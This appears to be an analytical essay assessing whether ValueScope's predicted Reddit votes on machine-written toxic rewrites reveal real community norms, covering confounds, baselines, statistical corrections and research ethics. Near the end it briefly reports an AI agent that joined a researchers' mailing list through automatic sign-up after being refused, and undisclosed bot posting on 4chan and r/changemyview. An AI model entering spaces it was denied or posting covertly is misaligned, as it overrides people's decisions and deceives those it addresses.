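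This study and ValueScope agree that toxicity lowers approval, but we can't tell whether they agree on how much. Most posts probably have toxicity scores close to zero, so one standard deviation may be a small step. If a standard deviation were 0.1 on Detoxify's scale, a post with a toxicity score 0.9 above the average would be nine standard deviations away, and its odds of a high score would be 37% lower. If a standard deviation were 0.3, the odds would be only 14% lower. Both figures assume that each standard deviation has the same effect.

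Goyal and colleagues also held other features constant, including negative emotion and informal language, so their 5% is the effect of toxicity beyond the anger and slang that usually come with it. A toxic variant changes all of these at once. They also studied posts, which start a discussion, while ValueScope studied comments, which reply to someone. People could react quite differently to rudeness about a film than to rudeness toward the person who recommended it.

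The 5% also doesn't show how any particular community reacts, because it is an average over 100 of them. Most could punish toxicity while a few reward it. The average therefore supports ValueScope's general result but not its comparisons between r/askscience and its parody, or between r/askmen and r/askwomen.

Goyal and colleagues also compared their findings with the written rules of five communities. The rules covered civility and formatting but contained almost nothing about most of the other features that won votes, such as giving reasons or making comparisons. So rules are a fairly good guide to what a community forbids, but their use for checking predicted votes is limited because they are a poor guide to what it upvotes.

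### Evidence that points the other way

Some comparisons of real messages suggest that more toxic messages tend to get more approval. In *VASTU*, highly upvoted comments were slightly more toxic than ordinary ones. Frimer and colleagues studied more than 1.2 million tweets by members of the US government and found that uncivil tweets got more likes than civil ones, according to *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (Markowitz and Taylor, 2025).

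Neither result shows that the tone itself won the approval, but the result for politicians suggests that people were judging something different from ValueScope's variants. A politician's insult often targets an opponent whom the readers also dislike, while ValueScope's very toxic variants can target the original poster, who is usually a fellow member. A community could punish insults to its own members and enjoy insults to outsiders, and a single toxicity curve would mix the two reactions.

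Reactions also depend on the platform and on what researchers count. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) examined fans of otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. Toxic posts typically got fewer likes and comments on Weibo, a Chinese social network, but tended to get more comments on Reddit. The Weibo result fits ValueScope's. The extra comments on Reddit don't necessarily mean approval, because people also reply to posts they hate.

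About two thirds of the 24,311 toxic posts on Weibo used slang or swapped in similar-sounding words to evade detection, and these got significantly more comments than the rest. Variants written in plain, generic insults would miss this kind of toxicity, which may be the kind members respond to most.

Highly upvoted comments also complicate the picture of supportiveness. An earlier version of *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* covered 85 communities and found humour among the qualities of popular comments in all 85, sarcasm in at least 70 and supportiveness in 61. Because humour appeared in every community, a liking for it in r/askscience is less surprising. But the qualities came only from popular comments, so they don't show whether unpopular ones were any less funny or supportive. The language model that named the qualities could also skip a comment it rated as undeserving of its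 votes, so this method would probably overlook a community that rewards abuse.

### Does approval lead to more toxicity?

Jackson's curve is useful to moderators partly because people are thought to adjust their behaviour to the approval they expect. Markowitz and Taylor tested a related idea on about 110 million messages from Parler, a lightly moderated social network popular with American conservatives. They asked whether people whose hateful messages got upvotes went on to write more hate, which is a different question from whether hateful messages get more upvotes than others.

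They counted a message as hateful if it contained a term from a list of 1,598 slurs and similar words, which gave them 3.7 million hateful messages. The results depended on how far ahead they looked:

- When a hateful post got more upvotes than its author usually received, the author's next post was slightly less likely to be hateful. The odds fell by about 4% for each standard deviation of upvotes. For comments, the fall was less than 1%.
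- Over the following week, more upvotes went with more hate, in both posts and comments.
- Over three or six months, there was no clear link for posts, and for comments the link was negative.
- For toxicity, upvotes on hateful comments went with less in the next comment but more over the following week and month.

Markowitz and Taylor suggest that people may write their next message before the votes on the last one have come in. That would explain why encouragement takes time to show, but not why the link turns negative later. Some of their effects were tiny and were statistically significant only because the sample was huge. The study is mixed evidence that votes influence behaviour, and it can't confirm or refute ValueScope's curves.

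Votes on a person's own comments may not be the main way people learn a community's norms. Rajadesingan and colleagues studied political subreddits whose share of toxic comments was stable but differed from the average. Newcomers' first comments nearly matched the local level of toxicity, although the same people had behaved differently elsewhere the month before. They kept posting toxic comments at their old rates in other political communities. They had apparently learned the norm by watching, before anyone had voted on their comments there. Votes may still matter, since newcomers could have seen those on other people's comments.

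### Which communities would be a hard test?

ValueScope has not found a preference for toxic comments in any of the 13 communities it studied. Perhaps none of them prefers such comments, but a method that favoured supportive comments everywhere, whatever members thought, would have given the same general result. Testing communities where there is good reason to expect a preference for toxic comments would tell these explanations apart.

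Many communities have a lot of toxicity. In *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), an average of 2.4% of a subreddit's content was toxic. Of 35,840 subreddits with stable levels at least 2 percentage points from that average, 5.1%, or about 1,800, were above it. Rajadesingan and colleagues found few toxic comments in one political subreddit, r/NeutralPolitics, and many in another, r/uncensorednews. If the predicted curves for those two looked alike, that would be a reason to doubt the method, though not proof that it had failed, since members may put up with toxicity they don't like.

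Another candidate is Voat, a site similar to Reddit that gained users when Reddit banned some of its communities. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) compared humour forums on the two sites. The average toxicity score in Voat's /v/funny rose from about 0.10 in early 2015 to over 0.25 by 2018, while r/funny's stayed flat. The Voat forum didn't collapse, and its toxic norms seem to have sustained themselves. If enough of its votes survive, researchers could train one predictor on the early period and another on the late one, then give both the same variants. If the method can detect tolerance of toxicity, the late predictor should show a smaller penalty for toxic variants.

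The clearest test case would be a forum like r/RoastMe, where people post photos of themselves and invite strangers to mock them. Researchers would know in advance that harsh comments should do better there than kind ones. ValueScope can't currently run this test because its filters remove comments on image posts.

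## Is the predicted reaction to generated text evidence about the real community?

No member of the 13 communities ever voted on a variant. To get from predicted scores to a statement about a community, a researcher has to take three steps:

1. The approval predictor gives toxic variants lower scores than their seeds.
2. If the variants had appeared on Reddit, members would have given them fewer votes, because of the toxicity.
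3. The community therefore has a norm against toxicity.

The first step is a calculation that anyone can repeat. Most of the difficulty is in the second step, which concerns votes that nobody cast. The third step has gaps even if the predicted votes are right. Park and colleagues note that Jackson's model covers only members' approval, and that a norm also includes beliefs about what people commonly do. For example, members of a trading forum may dislike insults and still regard them as normal.

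### What the measured difference contains

Let f(x) be the predicted score of a comment x, and v(x) the score that members would really give it. The predictor's error is e(x) = f(x) − v(x). Let y be the seed, y′ the variant that the language model wrote, and y* an ideal variant that differs from the seed only in toxicity. Then:

f(y′) − f(y) = [v(y*) − v(y)] + [v(y′) − v(y*)] + [e(y′) − e(y)]

In words:

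measured difference = true effect of toxicity + effect of off-target changes + change in the predictor's error

Suppose that "Check the fuse first" would get 6 points and an ideal toxic version would get 3. The model's variant is also longer and a little stilted, so it would get 2. The predictor gives the seed 7 points, which is 1 too many. It was trained on few insults and gives the variant 5, which is 3 too many. The measured difference is 5 − 7 = −2, the sum of a true effect of −3, an off-target effect of −1 and a change in error of +2.

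Other combinations give the same result:

| Community | True effect of toxicity | Off-target changes | Change in error | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −1 | +2 | −2 |
| B | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| D | +1 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

Members of Community A strongly dislike toxicity, those of C don't care about it and those of D enjoy it, but the method would report the same reaction for all three. Averaging over thousands of pairs removes the random part of each term but leaves any part that is consistently in the same direction.

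When Park and colleagues attribute the 3-point gain from "ty!" to "thank you" to formality, they treat the last two terms as zero.

### How Park and colleagues defend the inference

The researchers acknowledge that predicting approval of synthetic comments "may potentially add noise to our results" and that errors in their models could affect the later analysis. Their main defences are that they filtered the variants and had people check a sample, used differences between seed and variant instead of raw predictions, and compared the results with community rules and earlier research.

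The filters and human checks help limit off-target changes, although the checked sample contained very few toxic variants. They don't correct the predictor's errors, so a toxic variant that is fluent and faithful to the original comment can still get the wrong score.

Taking differences removes any error that the seed and the variant share. If the predictor overestimates every comment under a popular post by 5 points, the 5 points cancel. An error caused by the variant being toxic or machine-written remains in full.

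Park and colleagues also drew the seeds from comments that the predictor had not seen in training. A predictor can partly memorise the scores of its training comments, including those that did well by luck. If one of those lucky comments were used as a seed, the predictor would give it a high score and its unfamiliar variant an ordinary one, so rewriting would seem to lower the score whatever the tone.

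The comparison with written rules adds little, because even a badly biased method could agree with rules against personal attacks.

### The predictor learned from people and judges a machine

The approval predictor was trained on human comments, but Llama 3 wrote every variant. Software can usually tell the two kinds of text apart, so machine-like style could also affect the predicted approval, even though nobody trained the predictor to detect it. The direction of this effect is hard to guess. In a science forum, complete sentences and correct spelling may go with high scores, and the predictor may give a higher score to any text that has them, while in a forum full of memes the same polish may go with low scores.

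If machine style changed every variant's score by the same amount, it couldn't explain ValueScope's main result. Toxic variants lost predicted votes and supportive ones gained them, and a constant shift would move both in the same direction. But a constant shift could still distort the potential return difference, which depends on where zero lies. Suppose the true changes in approval at the five levels are −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2. Reward and punishment are equal, so the potential return difference is 0. If rewriting adds 0.5 to every variant, the changes become −1.5, −0.5, +0.5, +1.5 and +2.5, and the difference rises to 2.5. The best-liked level stays the same, but the community now appears to favour reward over punishment. This may partly explain why all 13 communities had positive differences.

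But the shift may not be constant. A model that writes encouragement well and insults clumsily would lose more points on toxic comments. Pagan and colleagues counted how often human and machine replies used words from 194 categories, such as optimism and affection. In their Reddit data, the models differed from people in categories including aggression and power. Some of the models that were hardest to detect differed in the most categories, so a variant that evades a detector may still express different emotions from a human comment.

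Experiments on text often have this problem of mixing the intended change with other changes. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that simple estimates of a text feature's effect can be badly biased, because the same words carry both the feature and other properties that researchers want to hold constant. The paper proposes a statistical adjustment to separate the two.

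### The toxic end of the curve is extrapolated

Because the training data leave out deleted comments, the predictor has to guess how members would react to abuse that it has rarely seen.

Suppose that civil comments in a community average 6 points, mildly rude ones 5 and rude ones 4, and that the training data contain nothing worse. The predictor might continue the trend and predict 3 points for outright abuse. Real members might tolerate some rudeness but vote abuse down to −10, and the training data would not show this sharp drop. A predictor may also default to a typical score when it gets little usable information from a comment, which would hide the drop too.

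It isn't clear how many very toxic comments the predictors were trained on. Park and colleagues drew ten very toxic comments from the 10,000 they had rated in each community, so the rate was probably at least about 0.1%. The data for r/asksciencediscussion contain 141,000 comments, but 50,000 served as seeds, which leaves at most 91,000 for training. At a rate of 0.1%, those would include about 90 very toxic comments. The true rate may be much higher, but Park and colleagues don't report it.

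This problem is less serious in the middle of the curve, where real comments are plentiful. Researchers could publish the number of training comments at each level and mark the part of the curve with little data. A claim that r/askscience prefers warm answers to curt ones would be much better supported than a claim about how it reacts to abuse.

### Comparing two machine-written versions

A person wrote the seed and a machine wrote the variant, so the main ValueScope comparison changes the author as well as the toxicity. A simple remedy is to compare the toxic variant with the neutral variant of the same seed:

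adjusted difference = f(toxic variant) − f(neutral variant)

Suppose the predicted scores are 7 for the seed, 6 for the neutral variant and 5 for the toxic one. Toxicity seems to lower the score by 2 points if the toxic variant is compared with the seed, but the neutral variant shows that 1 of those points comes from machine rewriting that didn't make the comment toxic. ValueScope already has neutral variants, so this comparison would need no new text.

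Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how much a baseline of this kind can matter. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It changed its answer 14.1% of the time when they paraphrased a sentence and left the gender alone. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first does not by itself show gender bias.

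They then reanalysed an earlier study which had reported that medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Once they allowed for paraphrasing, only 5 of 120 tests still found a significant effect. But the same approach still found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

Their warning only partly applies to ValueScope. They counted changed answers regardless of direction, while ValueScope averages gains and losses, so random sensitivity to wording mostly cancels out. The baseline still matters if rewriting tends to push scores in one direction.

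The neutral variant is also an imperfect baseline. ValueScope describes neutral comments as "usually short texts", so the neutral variant may be shorter than both the seed and the toxic variant. If it is, and the community likes detail, the comparison will understate the community's dislike of toxicity. Yang and colleagues address this by asking for a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text as the edit under test. For ValueScope, the equivalent would be a machine-written paraphrase that keeps the seed's tone and is roughly as long as the toxic variant.

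Even with a perfect baseline, it would be unclear which kind of toxicity a community was reacting to. A writer can make a comment toxic by swearing, sneering at the poster or insulting a third party, and a community might react differently to each. Yang and colleagues point out that an experiment on text measures the average effect of the particular versions it uses. ValueScope measures the effect of the insults that one Llama model tends to write. Researchers could ask the model for each kind of toxicity separately and check whether the reactions are similar.

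The reaction might also depend on who wrote the comment. ValueScope's chosen predictor ignores the author, so it predicts the same reaction to an insult whether it comes from a popular regular or a stranger. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal and colleagues found that newcomers' posts had about 6% lower odds of a high score.

### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) offers another way to cancel the side effects of rewriting. The paper studies reward models, which score a chat model's answers during training. Much like the approval predictor, a reward model takes a text in context and returns a number.

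Their method rewrites each text to change an attribute and then rewrites the result to change it back. It compares the two rewrites and ignores the original. For a toxic variant, this would mean:

adjusted difference = f(toxic variant) − f(toxic variant rewritten to the seed's original level)

If the language model corrects spelling whenever it rewrites something, both versions have correct spelling and the effect cancels.

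To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did and asked GPT-4o to change only the beginning, but it also fixed the typos. In one case, the reward model scored the original −7.6 and the first and second rewrites both −5.6.

- Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points.
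- Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of 0, which is correct.

Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became less accurate as the number of added typos increased, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. In a second test, on whether length affects a model that detects positive reviews, both estimates were close to zero. One rewrite can be enough, but it's hard to know in advance when.

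The method is unbiased under two assumptions, and both are harder to meet when the rewrites change toxicity. The first is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. But language models soften or refuse requests for insults far more often than requests for kindness. They may also add "you" when making a comment hostile and remove it when making it neutral, and these changes wouldn't cancel.

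The second assumption is that side effects change a comment's score by the same number of points whatever the tone. Suppose perfect grammar adds 1 point to friendly advice but takes 1 point from an insult by making it sound colder. The method would count this 2-point difference as part of the effect of toxicity, even though both rewrites have perfect grammar.

A comment rewritten from neutral to toxic and back should get roughly the same score as the seed. A large gap is a sign that rewriting changed something besides toxicity. This double rewriting is inexpensive; Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

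Double rewriting shows what a scoring model rewards, which is all that Reber and colleagues set out to measure. For ValueScope, the model must also predict correctly how community members react. If it is wrong about how they react to abuse, the estimate will be wrong too, even if double rewriting removes the errors introduced by rewriting.

### Testing the predictor on real toxic comments

Researchers can measure the predictor's error by setting aside real toxic comments before training and comparing their predicted scores with the scores they received. They would need to report the average error at each level of toxicity, not just how often the predictor ranks two comments correctly.

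Suppose that the civil comments set aside average 6 points and their predicted average is also 6, while the toxic ones average −1 and their predicted average is 3. The predictions are right on average for civil comments but 4 points too high for toxic ones, so the predicted fall would be 3 points when the true fall is 7.

A harder version of the test would imitate a strictly moderatedforum. Researchers could take a community with many toxic comments, such as r/wallstreetbets, and train one predictor on all its comments and another on only the non-toxic ones. They could then test both on real toxic comments. If the second predictor did much worse, that would be a reason to doubt the predictors for strictly moderated communities, because those predictors were also trained on data from which toxic comments had been removed.

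These tests use human comments, so they wouldn't show how the predictor handles the style of AI-written text. They also can't include comments that moderators deleted. Posting the AI-written variants in a live community would directly test whether the predicted reactions match real ones, but it would expose people to insults without their consent.

*The Language of Approval* estimated from real votes that one standard deviation of extra toxicity carries a 5% penalty. This allows an indirect check on the predicted reactions. Researchers could train a predictor on posts from the same communities, make toxic variants and measure their toxicity with the same detector. The predicted penalty may not match exactly, because a toxic rewrite also changes features that the estimate holds constant, but a penalty of 50% would be hard to explain that way.

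### Do the errors cancel between communities?

Researchers might hope that the method gets the ranking of communities right even if it gets the size of each reaction wrong. For two communities A and B:

measured gap = true gap + (off-target effect in A − off-target effect in B) + (change in error in A − change in error in B)

The last two terms vanish only if the off-target effects and the errors are the same in both communities. Suppose an insult actually lowers a comment's score by 3 points in both A and B. If A's predictor recovers 60% of that effect and B's recovers 30%, the measured drops are 1.8 and 0.9 points, and A appears to dislike toxicity twice as much as B.

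ValueScope gives some reasons to expect the predictors' errors to differ between communities. Each community has its own predictor, trained on anywhere from about 90,000 comments or fewer to many millions. Park and colleagues trained most predictors with five passes through the data, but used two for r/askmen, r/askwomen, r/wallstreetbets and r/libertarian to keep the total amount of training similar.

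The comparison between r/askmen and r/askwomen is therefore better matched than the one between r/askscience and its parody. The predictors for r/askmen and r/askwomen both had two passes, were about equally accurate from the text alone (59.3% and 60.2%), and worked with the same toxicity scorer. Differences between the models are thus fairly unlikely to explain the finding that r/askmen dislikes toxicity more. Far more variants survived filtering in r/askscience than in its parody, and the parody's predictor had less than half as much data.

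Researchers could also run the r/askmen variants through the r/askwomen predictor, and vice versa. If r/askmen's predictor penalised both sets more heavily than r/askwomen's did, the result couldn't be due to differences between the seeds or the insults. It could still be due to differences between the predictors.

### Why accuracy isn't enough

Other researchers face the same question when they use chat models in place of survey participants. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, review how such studies justify treating simulated answers as evidence about people. Many of the studies show that the simulation matches human data in one setting, then rely on it in another that has no human data for comparison. ValueScope likewise tests its predictor on real comments, then applies it to AI-written versions.

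Hullman and colleagues argue that this can't rule out systematic bias, even when the model is very accurate, because bias depends on whether the model's errors are related to the thing under study. If a model's predictions are 1 point too high for toxic comments and 1 point too low for an equal number of civil ones, its average error is zero, but the predicted difference between them is off by 2 points. They cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which labels that were 90% accurate gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. One would most expect ValueScope's predictor to make errors related to toxicity.

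Language models have a mixed record as simulated participants. In the largest comparison that Hullman and colleagues discuss, covering 156 published experiments, the models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. The simulated effects tended to be too large. On socially sensitive topics, such as race and gender, the share of effects the models reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

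These figures don't carry over directly to ValueScope. The simulations mostly prompted a chat model to predict how a person would respond, while ValueScope's predictor was trained on millions of real votes in the community it describes, which is a considerable advantage. But the drop in accuracy is still a reason for caution, because toxicity is also a sensitive topic and the communities include one for transgender people.

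Hullman and colleagues consider simulations suitable for exploration, such as choosing which hypotheses to test on people. For firm conclusions, they recommend combining the simulations' predictions with a sample of human data.

### Correcting the predictions with human judgements

A method for doing this comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Researchers make predictions for a large set of cases, collect human answers for a small random part of it, and use that part to measure how far off the predictions are:

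corrected average = average prediction over the large set − average of (prediction − human answer) over the small set

Suppose researchers have 10,000 very toxic variants of a community's comments and convert the predicted changes in approval to Jackson's scale from −4 to +4. The average predicted change is −1.0. Members then rate the seed and the variant in 200 randomly chosen pairs. In those pairs, the average predicted change is −1.1, but the members' ratings fall by an average of 2.0.

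- average error = −1.1 − (−2.0) = 0.9
- corrected average = −1.0 − 0.9 = −1.9

The predictor had noticed only about half of the members' disapproval.

The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of the errors ÷ n + variance of the predictions ÷ N)

n is the number of rated pairs, and N is the number of pairs with predictions only. The first part dominates because n is much smaller than N. The better the predictions follow the ratings, the smaller the errors and the narrower the margin. The figures in the table are based on assumed standard deviations of 1 for the predicted changes and 2 for the rated changes.

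| Correlation between predictions and ratings | Margin with predictions | Margin from the 200 ratings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | ±0.21 | ±0.28 |
| 0.36 | ±0.26 | ±0.28 |
| 0 | ±0.31 | ±0.28 |

With a correlation of 0.70, the predictions are as useful as about 160 extra rated pairs. The accuracy of ValueScope's predictor on text alone suggests a correlation nearer 0.36, which would make them as useful as only about 24. If the lower correlation also holds for changes in approval, nearly all the evidence would come from the human ratings, and researchers might do almost as well by asking members to rate 200 pairs in a version of Jackson's questionnaire.

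The last row shows that useless predictions make the estimate worse. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version of the method that avoids this by multiplying each prediction by a weight, λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 removes the predictions. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predictor is biased, and a well-chosen λ gives a margin no wider than that of the human answers alone.

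In its basic form, the correction requires the rated pairs to be a random sample of all the pairs. If researchers spared their raters the most offensive variants, the method would correct the predictions for mild insults but leave them wrong for severe ones. The raters must also represent the community. The method corrects the predictions to match ratings rather than votes, and what people say they approve of can differ from how they vote.

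The correction also removes only one of the two unwanted terms. Members who rate a long, stilted variant react to its length and style as well as its toxicity, so the corrected figure still includes the effect of those off-target changes. Researchers could address both problems by having members rate a machine-written neutral variant as well as the toxic one, and applying the correction to the difference in reaction between the two.

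### Causes inside a simulation

A related debate concerns simulated communities, in which language models play the members and researchers try out new rules or moderation tools. Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Causal*, argue that such simulations can look realistic without showing that anything caused anything. They ask researchers to separate two kinds of causal claim:

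- The probability of necessity is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without the cause, given that both occurred.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome, given that neither occurred.

Let p₁ be the share of cases with the outcome when the cause is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. Under two assumptions, the probabilities are:

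necessity = 1 − p₀/p₁

sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)

Their example is a bot that replies to the first rude message in a discussion. Suppose 30% of simulated discussions turn into severe harassment without the bot and 8% do with it. The probability of necessity is 1 − 0.08/0.30 = 0.73, so the bot would have prevented severe harassment in 73% of the discussions where it occurred without the bot. The probability of sufficiency is 1 − 0.70/0.92 = 0.24, so only 24% of the discussions that avoided severe harassment with the bot would have turned into it without the bot.

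The same calculation would work for toxic variants. Suppose 40% of them would get a negative score, compared with 10% of the neutral variants. The probability of necessity is 0.75, so three quarters of the rejected toxic comments would not have been rejected in a neutral tone. The probability of sufficiency is 0.33, so a third of the accepted neutral comments would have been rejected in a toxic tone. The first number would help a moderator explain why a particular comment was rejected, and the second would help someone advise newcomers on how to write.

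The first assumption is that no other factor affects both the outcome and whether the cause is present. Goyal and colleagues point out that a simulation satisfies this by design, because the researcher decides when to add the cause. ValueScope has the same advantage over studies of real comments, because every seed gets a toxic version. But making a comment toxic can also change other things about it, so off-target changes remain a problem.

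The second assumption is that toxicity never increases a comment's votes. A forum where some insults are jokes would violate it, because toxicity would raise the votes of some comments and lower those of others. The formulas would then give only minimum values. Researchers could look for this by reporting how many variants gained predicted votes from toxicity, which an average curve doesn't show.

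Using these formulas would also require changing ValueScope's predictor, because it predicts a typical score rather than the chance of each possible score. Suppose it predicts 2 points for every toxic variant, while the real scores would range from −10 to 20, with 30% of them negative. Counting the predicted scores below zero would give a rejection rate of 0% instead of 30%.

Goyal and colleagues call the results "simulator-conditional", meaning that they hold inside the simulation and apply to the real community only as far as p₀ and p₁ match their real values. Because an exact match may be unrealistic, they suggest a weaker test of whether the simulation ranks the effects correctly. A predictor that understated every reaction by half would pass this weaker test, even though its values would not match the real ones.

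### Which claims are best supported?

The same distinction applies to ValueScope, which supports relative claims better than absolute ones. From strongest to weakest, its claims about toxicity are:

1. **Within one community, members prefer supportive comments to toxic ones.** A constant effect of machine style can't produce this pattern, and real votes on posts also show a penalty for toxicity on average. However, the method has yet to show that it could detect a community with the opposite taste.
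2. **One community dislikes toxicity more than a similar one does.** The comparison between r/askmen and r/askwomen is the best example, because their predictors are fairly well matched. Swapping the variants would make it stronger.
3. **One community dislikes toxicity more than a very different one does.** In the comparison between r/askscience and its parody, the predictors, the seeds and the share of surviving variants all differ, so the errors are less likely to cancel.
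4. **A community rewards more than it punishes.** This depends on where zero lies, and rewriting alone could move it. A neutral or paraphrased baseline is essential.
5. **Toxicity costs a comment a certain number of votes.** This requires all the unwanted terms to be close to zero, or a correction based on human judgements. For the worst abuse, where the predictor has the least data, the predicted number is little more than a guess.

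## When is it acceptable to produce harmful text for measurement?

Park and colleagues never posted their toxic variants, so nobody received one as a reply. This avoids the most obvious harm of abusive text, but writing and storing it still creates risks, mostly for people who don't know it exists.

### Who bears the risks?

Annotators face the most direct risk because they have to read the text. ValueScope exposed them to little abuse, since they checked only a few toxic variants. A more convincing check would expose them to more. If three people each read 200 very toxic variants from each of the 13 communities, they would do 7,800 readings in total. The coders for *What Parents Can See* (2026), a comparison of how parents and teenagers discuss AI companions on Reddit, took a similar risk by reading distressing posts, but they knew what to expect and could stop at any point.

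Every toxic variant also involves the author of the seed comment and the person that comment answered. Suppose someone asks r/asktransgender how to talk to their parents, and a member replies with encouragement. A model could turn that reply into an attack on the person who asked. Neither person is likely to suffer if the text stays private, though both might object to this use of their words. If it leaked, readers could use a distinctive phrase the model kept to find either of them.

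A variant can also insult a whole group, because a model asked for a very toxic comment about gender may add a slur or stereotype that the seed didn't contain. The text does little harm while nobody reads it, but some annotators may belong to the group, and publishing it could expose many more people to it.

A report that a forum tolerates abuse could damage its reputation, attracting people who want to be abusive and putting off everyone else. Publishing only overall results doesn't prevent this, because the overall result is what does the damage. Zent, Yong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond the Individual* that the usual rules of research ethics protect individuals and were never meant to cover effects on online communities. They held nine workshops with members and organisers of Wikipedia, r/AskHistorians and two health support sites. Participants linked the harms and benefits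 of research to whether it helped or hindered the community's own purpose.

A harasser could misuse the method by generating many versions of an insult, running them through the approval predictor and posting the one most likely to get upvotes. The predictor's modest accuracy limits this danger for now, but any improvement that helped moderators would also help harassers.

### Do the benefits outweigh the risks?

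In their ethics statement, Park and colleagues argue that it is acceptable to produce toxic text for their measurements. Moderators and platform developers can use the method to understand how communities respond to toxicity and to monitor their own. The researchers also used the toxic text only to calculate overall results, and they say they won't release it.

Keeping the text private makes reuse less likely, but it doesn't address the authors' lack of consent or the risk of labelling a community unfairly. The benefit to moderators, meanwhile, depends on whether the results are right. A moderator who wrongly concludes that members don't mind insults might stop removing them, and the people who receive the insults might leave. The expected value of a study is therefore roughly:

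expected value = p × B − (1 − p) × M − H

Here p is the chance that the result is right, B is the benefit of a right result, M is the damage from a wrong one, and H is the harm from producing the text. If B is 10, M is 6 and H is 1, the study is worthwhile only if p is above 7/16, or about 44%. Real harms are harder to quantify, but the formula shows that it isn't enough to compare B with H, as the ethics statement does, because that leaves out p and M.

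ValueScope's best-supported finding is that members prefer supportive comments to toxic ones. This is also its least useful finding for moderators, since most of them already know it. It would be more useful for them to know how their community differs from others or how strongly it reacts to severe abuse, but the evidence for those results is weaker.

Researchers can only find out whether a method works by trying it, which is a good reason to run a trial. But the trial can be small, and it should use the least harmful text that will show whether the method works.

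Medicine has similar rules for challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) applies them to social research that exposes people to something harmful, such as misinformation or bots. Researchers should first show that no safer method would work, and then use the smallest effective dose. The paper lists simulations and archived data among the safer methods, which counts in ValueScope's favour. But the two rules are also a useful test of how much toxic text an offline study needs.

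One safer method is to start with toxic comments that people have already written. Researchers could take "Only an idiot forgets the fuse", have a model write a civil version and compare the two versions' predicted scores. This produces no new abuse, and researchers can check the toxic comment's predicted score against its real one. However, strictly moderated communities have few such comments. The people targeted by the abuse may also not want researchers to circulate it.

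Another option is to drop the "very toxic" level and keep "somewhat toxic". This would halve the number of requests for toxic text, from 1.3 million to 650,000, and remove the worst abuse, where the predictor is least reliable. But the curve would be shorter and couldn't show whether approval suddenly collapses when rudeness becomes abuse.

The number of variants is the hardest part to justify. If the predicted changes in approval have a standard deviation of 1, averaging 1,000 variants gives a margin of error of about ±0.06, and averaging 50,000 gives about ±0.01. Producing 1,000 variants at each of the two toxic levels for each of the 13 communities would require 26,000, or 2% of what Park and colleagues requested. More variants help researchers study rare subjects separately, but they don't correct systematic errors, which could easily be larger than 0.06.

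Generating 1.3 million variants is not 50 times as harmful as generating 26,000 if nobody reads them. A small offline trial is easy to defend, but generating the full number of very toxic variants is hard to justify until someone has shown that the predictor works on severely abusive comments.

### Do the authors of public comments need to consent?

In the United States, federal rules on human-subjects research often don't cover studies of archived public posts. *r/ADHD* (2026) used such posts to study time management among people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The researchers contacted nobody and collected no usernames, so the work fell outside the federal definition of research on human subjects. They still recognised that members have an interest in privacy, especially when discussing a stigmatised condition under a pseudonym.

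Asking everyone is also impractical. Park and colleagues would have had to contact the writers of up to 650,000 seed comments. *What Parents Can See* adds that contacting people about sensitive posts, many of them by minors, would itself have been intrusive.

But many researchers don't treat public access as permission. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a subreddit about downloadable models, notes that users may think of their posts as semi-private. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) cites evidence that some people are uncomfortable with research on their public posts, and its researchers offered to remove data on request. For *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (2025), the researchers could exempt themselves from ethical review, but they followed advice by Fiesler and colleagues to consider harm to the community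 as well as to individuals.

Internet researchers recently faced this question as subjects. In October 2026, an AI agent introduced itself on the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers. The association had already refused it, but it had joined through an automatic sign-up and read the list for weeks. The association removed it within hours of its introduction. As Kettemann argues in *Klopft ein KI-Agent an die Tür*, public access to a conversation has never meant consent to every use of it.

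In ValueScope, Park and colleagues went further than the other Reddit studies. They followed the same people from one community to another, which required some way of identifying their accounts, and they changed what people had written. Someone who accepts researchers counting their comments might still object to a machine making those comments abusive. Researchers could find out by describing the procedure to a sample of Reddit users and asking whether they would object.

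### The r/changemyview experiment

Posting generated text in a live community raises much more serious problems. In an early case, the YouTuber and researcher Yannic Kilcher trained a language model called GPT-4chan on a notoriously offensive board of the forum 4chan. In 2022, he let bots post thousands of its messages on that board without telling users, and released the model for download. Many AI researchers condemned this, and the site that hosted the model blocked access to it.

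The best-known case took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly tested whether language models could change posters' minds. The experiment measured persuasion, not toxicity, but it shows what can happen when researchers test generated comments on people without their consent.

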